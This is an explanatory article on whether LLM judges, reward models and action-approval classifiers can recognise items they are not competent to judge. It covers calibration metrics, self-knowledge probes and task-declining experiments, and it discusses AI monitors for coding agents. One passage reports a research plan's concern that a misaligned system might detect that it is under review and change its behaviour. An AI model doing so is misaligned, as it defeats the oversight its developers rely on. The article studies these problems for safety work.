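# Do language models know when they are out of their depth? Self-knowledge of competence and abstention by LLM judges

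## What it means to know whether you can answer

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the checking of other language models. An LLM judge is given a question and either one answer to grade or two to choose between. Developers use these verdicts to rank models, select training data and decide whether an automated system may go ahead with an action. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) says the practice was originally meant to replace human annotators. A human marker who meets a question outside their field can hand it to a colleague. To do the equivalent, a language model would have to recognise the items it is not competent to judge and decline them.

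Reward models and approval judges do closely related work. Developers train a reward model on human preferences to score answers, and usually use those scores to train another model. An approval judge has the narrower task of predicting whether a human overseer would approve an answer or an action. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on a user's computer, already routinely use something close to an approval judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews each action of the company's coding agent, replacing the permission prompts users previously had to click through. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar reviewer for OpenAI's agent, Codex. Both systems replace a human approver, but neither is a pure approval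 judge, because each applies security rules as well as interpreting what the user wants.

### Why a judge must be able to decline

A judge can be out of its depth because, as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out, its training data may contain little on recent events, rare entities or specialised domains. If the only permitted outputs are "correct" and "incorrect", the judge will still produce one of them, and that verdict will look the same as a well-founded one. Abstention means declining to give a verdict, and escalation means passing the declined item to a stronger judge or a human. In medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes it as still unclear whether an automated judge can recognise that it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable judgment.

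*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research plan, makes the most explicit safety case for abstention. It argues that human oversight of every action by a very capable system would be too expensive, even with AI assistance, so developers will delegate most of it to cheaper AI systems. The plan uses the term "judge models" for LLM judges, reward models and the monitors that watch deployed systems. Because these models are cheap, they will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee and less accurate than the expensive oversight they replace. This is tolerable because a judge model can ask for guidance instead of settling every case itself. To ask at the right moments, it must "know what it doesn't know", so the plan calls for its uncertainty to be well calibrated with respect to the most reliable oversight available.

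Shah and colleagues add that training has already pushed the overseen system to behave well in common situations, so a judge matters most in rare or unfamiliar ones, where its own training helps it least. They do not expect judges to generalise perfectly to such cases, but hope that a judge will at least be appropriately uncertain there. They also note that a misaligned system might work out that it is under review and adapt its behaviour, a problem that most methods for estimating uncertainty do not account for.

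This argument is about what a judge would need, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that language models are "spotty" at reporting their uncertainty. Being "calibrated" is also not enough for the argument on its own.

### Calibration and discrimination

The standard illustration of calibration is weather forecasting, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) takes from a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid. At a minimum, a forecaster's average forecast should match the overall frequency of rain. Dawid's stricter standard requires a match at every probability the forecaster uses, so it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated judge is right 70% of the time when it gives verdicts with 70% confidence.

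The confidence may be the probability the model assigns to the words of its verdict, or a figure it states when asked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that one of these can be well calibrated while the other is not. Much of the literature also uses two quantities from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability it gives, without seeing a proposed answer, that it can answer a question correctly.

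Given a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each item, researchers mostly report three measures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A score of zero is perfect. The score depends on the choice of groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a predictor can push it towards zero simply by giving the overall accuracy every time.

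The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a predictor gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. This matters for DeepMind's proposal because Shah and colleagues note that calibration requires no extra work when developers train a judge with such a rule on the same distribution of items it will face, but a judge adapted from a general-purpose language model has not been trained this way.

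AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect prediction drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving them all would leave AUROC unchanged but ruin calibration.

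A small example shows how far apart these measures can be. Suppose a judge marks ten answers and gets six verdicts right and four wrong. It attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every one. Among its 60% verdicts exactly 60% are right, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. Yet nothing in its output distinguishes the six good verdicts from the four bad ones. There are 24 ways to pair a right verdict with a wrong one, all 24 are ties, and AUROC is 0.5. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same constant 0.6 to make the point. It helps to set this judge (A) beside two others that reach the same ten verdicts with different confidences:

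| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six right verdicts | 0.6 on all | 0.8 on four, 0.4 on two | 0.95 on all |
| Confidence on the four wrong verdicts | 0.6 on all | 0.8 on one, 0.4 on three | 0.85 on all |
| ECE (groups 0.1 wide) | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Judge B is as well calibrated as Judge A and far more useful. Judge C is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score of the three, although it gives every right verdict higher confidence than any wrong one.

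An approval judge could easily end up in A's position. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A program that gave every action a 97% chance of approval would therefore be calibrated to its users overall, but it would provide no information about which 3% they reject.

### Coverage, selective risk and the decision to answer

Once a judge may abstain, coverage and selective risk replace accuracy over all items as the figures of interest. Coverage is the share of items on which the judge gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. If Judge B abstains below 0.5, it has a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 20%, compared with an error rate of 40% if it answers every item. A cutoff of 0.9 gives Judge C 60% coverage and no errors. No cutoff helps Judge A, which either answers all ten items and gets four wrong or answers none.

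Neither risk nor coverage means much alone, since a judge could reach zero risk by answering one easy item and declining the rest. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two usual approaches, which are to set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or to set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took the first approach to image recognition in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while still classifying almost 60% of the test images. An error meant that the true label was not among the system's five best guesses. Later work has sought similar statistical guarantees for LLM judges.

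How many correct answers a model must withhold to reduce its error rate depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Bringing the error rate down to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from 0.95 upwards. According to their review, published AUROCs for factual question answering mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. These percentages do not transfer directly to LLM judges, because the exact losses depend on the shape of the simulated confidence scores and answering trivia is a different task from judging. But judges, too, will surely lose fewer correct answers when their confidence separates right from wrong more reliably.

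Where should the cutoff lie? If one can put a price on mistakes, a short calculation settles it. Give the judge 1 point for a right verdict, 0 for declining and −L for a wrong verdict, where L is the penalty. If its chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

Declining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile only when p(1 + L) − L is greater than 0, that is, when

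p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 1, the judge should answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 with L = 3 and to 100/101, or about 0.99, with L = 100. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) train models with this scoring rule in *Honesty over Accuracy*, and suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. Kalai and colleagues state the same rule in terms of a confidence target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for each mistake. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but the formula gives 3.) Setting L to zero gives the scoring of an ordinary exam, where a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so a guess is always worth making. Most benchmarks for language models still work that way.

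The rule takes p as given, so it depends on the judge's calibration. Suppose L = 3 for the three judges above. Judge A never reaches 0.75, so it declines everything and scores 0. Judge B answers the five items it rates at 0.8, gets four right and one wrong, and scores 4 − 3 = 1. Judge C has the best discrimination of the three, but all its confidences exceed 0.75, so it answers everything and scores 6 − 12 = −6. If someone had checked C's record on labelled examples and raised its cutoff to 0.9, it would have scored 6. Labelled items used this way are called a calibration set, and they can correct for poor calibration when a judge has good discrimination. They wouldn't help Judge A, because its confidences don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

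The scoring is also simpler than most real cases. Declining usually creates work, because somebody has to look at the item. If each referral loses c points, the threshold falls to (L − c)/(1 + L), so with L = 3 and c = 0.4 the judge should answer above 0.65. An approval judge probably also needs two penalties, since letting a destructive command through does more damage than holding up a harmless one. The threshold for approving would then be higher than the threshold for blocking.

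Learning theory offers a much stricter standard, under which a single wrong prediction counts as failure. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) calls it KWIK learning, after the title's initials. At each step the learner receives an input, which an adversary may choose, and either makes a prediction or replies "I don't know". Every prediction must be accurate to within a small margin, and the probability that any prediction in a run misses that margin must stay below a limit set in advance. The learner may say "I don't know" only a bounded number of times, and after each such reply it sees the true label or a noisy observation of it. The simplest algorithm keeps a list of every rule consistent with the data so far and predicts only when they all agree. When they disagree, the true label eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with 90 candidate rules says "I don't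 know" at most 89 times. For some classes of rule, a KWIK learner may need exponentially many "I don't know" replies where a learner that is free to guess makes only a handful of mistakes. The accuracy requirement assumes that the true rule is on the list, which nobody can promise for a language model judging open-ended text. A judge in use also doesn't learn the right verdict after abstaining, unless escalation brings in someone who can supply it.

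### Two meanings of a right verdict

All of these measures need a label that marks each verdict right or wrong, and researchers have used two different kinds. The first is agreement with humans. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* treats this as the most important test because LLM judges began as substitutes for human annotators, and computes it as the percentage of items on which judge and human give the same result. The second is correctness, which *JudgeBench* (2024) uses in a departure from earlier work on human preference. It is a test set of difficult answer pairs that scores judges on whether they identify the factually and logically correct response.

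The two labels can favor different responses to the same item. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgeProfile* that a response with a correct final answer may be harder to read than its rival, or less complete in its reasoning. Their collection of 50,013 response pairs contains both kinds of label. For some items only agreement is available, because no fact settles whether a reply is interesting or detailed enough. It then also matters whose judgment is used. On 21 pairs that Cao and colleagues selected because LLM judges had disagreed about them, seven human raters agreed with one another on the better response only 57.6% of the time.

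DeepMind's standard, calibration to the most reliable oversight available, is stricter than matching a user's quick approval but weaker than matching the truth. Developers of coding agents have measured against both user approval and a more reliable label. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved in OpenAI's own traffic. In a separate test on synthetic dangerous actions, it denied 90.3% of those in one class of overreaching behaviour.

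Anthropic tested its classifier and human reviewers on the same commands, so we can compute both the classifier's correctness and its agreement with humans from one experiment. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier alone blocked 800 and the humans alone blocked 6, so by subtraction both blocked 137 and both let 110 through. The classifier was therefore correct on 89% of the commands and agreed with the humans it replaced on 247, or 23%. However, every command was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored perfectly on correctness, and the testers were not guarding their own files.

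## Probabilities read from the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every possible next one. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed how to use those probabilities to test whether a model can tell what it knows, and much of the later work builds on theirs. They studied four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. These were mostly base models, trained to predict text but not yet to behave as assistants, and they were far weaker than the models that now serve as judges. The exact scores are therefore out of date, but several of the patterns have reappeared in models from 2025 and 2026.

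### Multiple choice and "none of the above"

The first test used multiple-choice questions. The prompt gave a question and possible answers labelled (A), (B) and (C), and the researchers read off the probability the model gave each letter. On BIG Bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models, the probabilities from the 52-billion-parameter (52B) model came close to the share of options that were right. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, calibration had no visible relation to accuracy. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a judge to recognise its weak subjects, because a model that does badly on a subject can still give suitably modest probabilities there.

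Calibration depended a good deal on the question format. If the prompt doesn't list the options, the model's probability for the right answer is split among "Washington", "George Washington" and every other way of writing the name. Even when the options were listed, calibration was worse when the model had to copy out the full answer than when it only had to give a letter.

A model can do well on such an exam by comparing the options, without judging whether any of them is right. To test whether models can make that judgment, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". On MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy dropped sharply and calibration on the last option became much worse. The 52B model gave "none of the above" too little probability, and providing five or twenty solved examples didn't fix this. The replacement can invalidate a question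 that has no single right answer, but the researchers thought it made sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about whether a judge would avoid a "cannot tell" option in the same way. "None of the above" is a claim about the answers, whereas "cannot tell" is a claim about the judge. A judge may be certain that both answers are wrong, or it may be unable to choose between two answers when one must be right. Base models from 2022 are also a poor guide to how often a current assistant would decline. Still, the result is a reason to measure how a judge uses such an option, on items where declining is correct, before relying on it. A developer could also leave the option out and have a separate program abstain whenever the judge's probability for its verdict is too low.

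The result applies more directly to judges that compare two answers. Such a judge only has to decide which answer is better, so a 90% preference for the first is no evidence that either is correct.

### A model grading its own answers

Open-ended questions have no lettered options to choose from, so Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then, in effect, act as an LLM judge of it. They showed the model its answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

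P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50% when the prompt contained no graded answers from the same task, although the 52B model's correct answers still tended to score higher than its wrong ones. Adding twenty graded examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so the examples probably helped the model set its probabilities at the right level more than they helped it tell which answers were wrong.

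The model judged its answers even better when it saw some of its other attempts. For example, a model asked for the third US president might answer James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. The researchers showed it all five answers and asked whether "James Monroe" was right. This helped considerably on tasks with short answers, but less on computer programs and mathematical word problems, where answers are long. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be correct than answers in general, and the gap widened as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models' ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them.

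In the same test, graders of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. One possible reason is that a model's own mistakes are, almost by definition, answers it rates as plausible. If so, a judge's good results on answers from weaker models will overstate how well it grades answers from models as capable as itself.

Most LLM judges today are assistants, and the further training that turns a model into an assistant can damage its calibration. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined versions of their models trained on human preferences, which at first appeared badly overconfident. Flattening the probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests. They warned that heavier training of this kind might damage calibration in ways that such an adjustment could not fix.

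P(True) remains useful for ranking answers, but it still needs recalibration before it can be used as a probability. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), it separated a model's successes from its failures with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 across eight settings, better than a classifier that reads the model's internal state. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reads both P(True) and P(IK) from the letters of a two-option question, and recalibrates both on labelled items before treating either as the chance of being correct.

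### Predicting success before answering

P(True) can only be computed for a proposed answer. To estimate P(IK), the probability that the model can answer a question at all, Kadavath and colleagues added a small output, or "head", to the model and trained it to predict success from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which trained the head to predict a probability of two thirds. Training adjusted the whole model along with the head. The researchers also tried having the model state its confidence in words, but dropped the idea after early experiments showed no major gain.

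Strictly speaking, P(IK) predicts whether a model will answer correctly, not whether it knows the answer. AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out to the team that a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked a number at random.

The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. On new trivia questions, the 52B model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. Two heads were also tested on other tasks. The first was trained on trivia alone, and the second on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. Neither head was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

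| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training | Brier, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Trained only on trivia, the head separated easy from hard questions even better in arithmetic than in trivia. On the other three tasks it was only somewhat better than chance. Its calibration suffered more than its discrimination. On LAMBADA its predictions were so uniformly low that its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% every time.

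Broader training improved every row, but four of the five tasks were included in that training, so only GSM8K tests generalisation in the right-hand columns. Its AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752, and calibration improved too. However, the head trained on trivia had mostly underestimated the model's chances on these problems, while the head trained on four tasks overestimated them. Raising all the predictions to correct the first head's error would have made the second head worse. An operator needs labelled items from the new task to know which correction to apply.

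P(IK) also responded to what was in the prompt, although nobody had trained it to. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was added. Hints towards the solution of a maths problem also raised it, while hints for a different problem lowered it. Hints containing faulty reasoning partly misled the head. A judge always has somebody else's reasoning in its prompt, so this suggests that a plausible wrong solution could raise its confidence as well as lead it to the wrong verdict.

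A predictor of P(IK) could also do well by learning which questions are hard for models in general, without learning anything about the particular model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two differently trained models and found only a small model-specific effect. *Knowing Without Naming* likewise concludes that its classifier mostly picks up difficulty shared between models. This matters less for abstention than for self-knowledge, because an item that most models get wrong is a good one to abstain on. It would still matter for a judge that fails on items most models get right.

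### Confidence in one answer and confidence in the model

Kadavath and colleagues scored P(IK) against the share of sampled answers that were correct. Most later research scored confidence against one answer at a time. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the earlier target and defines it as capability calibration. Let μ be the probability that an answer sampled from the model to a question is correct. Confidence s is perfectly calibrated to capability when s = μ for each question, and the score over a set of questions is the average of (s − μ)².

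Suppose a model gets a question right seven times out of ten. The best possible forecast is 0.7. Judged against single answers, this perfect forecast still has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Judged against capability, it scores 0. The difference is the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, μ(1 − μ), and Yang and colleagues prove that the same holds in general:

capability score = expected single-answer score − average of μ(1 − μ)

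The appropriate target depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to accept a verdict the judge has already given needs the chance that this verdict is right, while someone deciding whether to send the item to this judge at all needs μ.

Yang and colleagues estimated μ from 100 answers per question, for three open models and seven sets of questions. No method of getting a confidence was best for every model and question set. Asking for a number in words worked best for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and classifiers reading internal activations were generally best for the other two. Asking a yes-or-no question about whether the model could answer, similar to an untrained P(IK), sometimes gave very inaccurate confidences. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions of which Qwen3-8B answers only 3% correctly, this method had a Brier score of 0.60, about twice as bad as confidences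 drawn at random. Refitting the confidences to labelled questions reduced the score to 0.03, but their rank correlation with actual success was −0.06. Refitting had matched the confidences to the model's low success rate on SimpleQA without helping to identify the few questions it answers correctly.

### Probes and where they transfer

Classifiers that read a model's internal activations are called probes. Activations are the thousands of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a question. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results into a single score. Training changes only the probe's weights and leaves the model unchanged, and applying the probe takes less computation than generating one token.

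Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used about the simplest probe possible in *No Answer Needed*. They averaged a model's activations over the trivia questions it went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and drew a line from the second average to the first. A new question's score is the position of its activations along that line. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

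The probes reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions. On other factual questions, about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born or who won an Olympic medal, they scored between 0.59 and 0.88. They scored 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums, but were close to chance on the maths word problems in GSM8K, at 0.50 to 0.60. Three years earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had similarly found, using a different method, that training on trivia carried over to arithmetic but only weakly to maths word problems.

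The same study also tested a predictor that used only the text of the question. It beat the probes on trivia for most of the models but did much worse than them on the other factual datasets. So activations contain information about likely success that the wording of a question lacks, or at least information that generalizes better across topics.

Probes can predict a model's success on maths problems when they are trained on maths. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on maths and programming problems and got AUROCs above 0.7 for most models. For one small maths model the figure was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on word frequencies. They then sent each problem to whichever of five model configurations offered the best trade-off between predicted success and cost. On a standard set of maths problems, this matched the strongest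 configuration for about 70% less money.

However, their probes became less accurate when a model reasoned for longer. As gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the share of maths problems it solved rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The probe uses activations from before the model starts writing, so its predictions cannot reflect the reasoning that follows. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort but did worse than the linear probe in another test. The activations were also a much better guide to which problems human students find hard than to which ones the model would fail. Probes are likely to have the same problems with a judge that reasons at length before its verdict, and might flag items that people find hard but the judge does not.

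Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer between maths and code, but Yang and colleagues tested their probes across subjects and found severe failures. The table gives Brier scores for gpt-oss-20b and the share of each set that the model answers correctly. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

| Probe trained on | TriviaQA (65% correct) | SimpleQA (4% correct) | GSM8K (96% correct) | MATH-500 (96% correct) |
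|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SimpleQA | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random confidences | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

A probe trained on grade-school maths scored a poor 0.86 on SimpleQA. The model gets nearly all of those questions wrong, so the probe must have been close to certain of success on most of them. The probe trained on SimpleQA made the opposite mistake on maths, underestimating the model's chance of success. It also failed on TriviaQA, although both sets consist of factual questions, so a shared subject is evidently not enough. I think the probes carried over the general difficulty of their training questions.

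The most likely explanation is that a probe trained on questions that are almost all easy or almost all hard learns to predict similar success rates on other datasets. The probe trained on TriviaQA, where the model often succeeds and often fails, generalized best to other datasets.

Training a probe on more than one subject helps only sometimes. Yang and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA and GSM8K combined, and it did better on some datasets than probes trained on either alone. On MATH-500, however, it did worse for all three models than a probe trained only on GSM8K.

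Other researchers have trained probes to tell whether a statement or a finished answer is true, which is closer to a judge's job. These probes also transfer poorly. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which is below chance. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction from the one the TruthfulQA probes had learned. Below-chance scores are especially bad for abstention, because a judge using such a probe would decline to answer more often when its verdict was right than when it was wrong.

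*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found the same separation, with successful transfer only between tasks whose probes pointed in similar directions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) argues that a model separately encodes whether a statement is factually correct, whether a sentence completion is plausible and whether an answer reflects an appropriate level of confidence, so no single "correctness" direction covers all three. Transfer can work one way only. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict how a model would respond when asked to verify its answer. A probe trained on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.934 on trivia, but one trained on trivia scored 0.587 on MNLI.

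Training a probe on several question sets at once is the most promising remedy so far. In *The Confidence Manifold*, it raised transfer scores by 23 to 42 points on the models and question sets reported. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also cites gains from joint training, and evidence that paraphrases and typing errors can disrupt a probe. For a judge that sees many kinds of item, this approach requires labelled examples of each kind, and it doesn't settle how to handle a new kind.

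### Detecting an error without predicting failure

A judge has to do more than notice that something is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used arithmetic problems of two to four steps to separate noticing an error from succeeding. They replaced the model's answer to one step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue. Linear probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model configurations. The probes scored above 0.91 on kinds of error they had not been trained on.

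The same probes could not predict whether the final answer would be wrong. In some of the corrupted problems, the error led the model to a wrong answer on a problem it could otherwise solve. When Goel and colleagues used the probes to separate these from the other corrupted problems, the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. The models' own statements did not help either. The ordinary assistants never hedged, and when the researchers asked for a confidence score, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, where error rates were similar.

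This is weaker evidence against probes than it may seem. Goel and colleagues trained their probes to detect corruption, and every problem in the second comparison was corrupted, so there was little reason to expect the scores to differ between successes and failures. A probe trained to predict failure directly might have done better, as Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes did on other maths problems. The models were also small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and solved under a third of even the clean problems. The experiment does show that a model can have a clear internal trace of an error and still give an answer that doesn't take the error into account. A developer who finds such a trace in a judge would therefore still have to check it against the judge's verdicts.

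### From a signal to a decision

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers read the signal and could use it to rank questions or to discard answers that scored below a cutoff. The evidence is mixed on whether the model itself uses the same information when it decides to answer or decline.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed for an answer. These replies clustered on the questions with the lowest probe scores, lower than those for questions the models answered incorrectly. This may be a sign that the models decline when their internal estimate is low, but they may instead have learned to decline questions about obscure people, which are also the ones they get wrong.

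*Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which a model answered a question, stated its confidence and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while recalibrated token probabilities did track correctness. In Google's Gemma models, altering the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. *Not One Belief* also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction that predicts accuracy was almost unrelated to the direction behind stated confidence. Applying a cutoff to a model's token probabilities may therefore be a better way to decide when it should abstain than letting the model choose.

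## Predicting success and declining costly tasks

Companies that sell access to a model often keep its activations private, and some do not provide usable token probabilities either. A developer can still ask the model how likely it is to succeed at a task and let it decline. Experiments that combine the two test the model's decisions as well as its estimates. Many use programming tasks, because automated tests can show whether an attempt worked.

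### Forecasts before the work begins

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three such experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. Each prompt presented a task, told the model not to solve it, and asked for the probability that it would solve it correctly in one attempt. The model attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise have worked out the solution before giving its estimate.

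Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at predicting their own success than less capable ones. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell and AUROC tended to rise with general capability, but most still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

Falling overconfidence is weak evidence of self-knowledge on its own, because a model that predicts 90% for everything becomes less overconfident just by solving more tasks. Such a model's AUROC would not rise, so the rise in AUROC is better evidence that later Claude models knew more about which tasks they could do.

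### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor and received nine offers, one at a time. It earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code and got nothing for declining. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether it passed. All earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the prompt, along with advice to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

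Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used each of the 512 possible patterns of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so half the contracts at every position were solvable. (GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out later and got a slightly modified set.) A model that accepted or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

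This design leaves out the 676 tasks on which some models succeeded and others failed. A contractor could play perfectly by recognising what is hard for language models in general, so good results would not show that a model knows its own strengths.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to earn considerably more over the series of contracts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and earned roughly nothing. Every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50% to the end, even though it could not do half of the tasks.

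The models that earned more did so mostly by declining more often. Claude Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the rate a perfect forecaster would have. The arithmetic shows how this can pay. If a model accepts a share A of the solvable tasks and a share B of the unsolvable ones, then

average profit per contract = ½ × (A − B) dollars

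Suppose a model with an AUROC of about 0.70 accepts 96% of the tasks it can solve and 85% of those it can't. It earns ½ × (0.96 − 0.85), or 5.5 cents per contract. If it raises its cutoff and accepts 64% and 36% instead, it earns 14 cents, even though it ranks the tasks the same way. The original cutoff was so low that the ranking hardly affected which tasks the model accepted. Raising the cutoff of Judge C, the overconfident judge in the earlier example, worked in the same way.

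### Sensible choices from inflated estimates

A contractor can lose money because it misjudges its chances or because it chooses badly given what it believes. Barkan and colleagues separated these explanations by checking whether each model accepted when its stated probability of success was above some cutoff and declined when it was below. A rational cutoff may depend on how much money one already has, so they fitted a separate cutoff for each running total. The cutoffs reproduced nearly all of the decisions.

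They also used the cutoffs to work out how much weight each model gave to gains and losses. Write w for the running total and u(w) for the value of having it. At the cutoff probability p, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Only relative values matter, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Suppose a model with no money yet accepts a task only when its chance of success is above 0.8. At 0.8 it is indifferent between accepting and declining, so 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, which gives u(−1) = −4. The model acts as though losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. A model that weighted them equally would accept any task with a chance of success above 0.5.

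Every model preferred more money to less, as a rational agent should, and was averse to risk. Their choices were therefore approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high. Risk aversion also explains why Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts after lowering its forecasts only slightly. A risk-averse model needs a higher probability of success to accept a contract, and a small drop in its forecasts can move many tasks below that cutoff.

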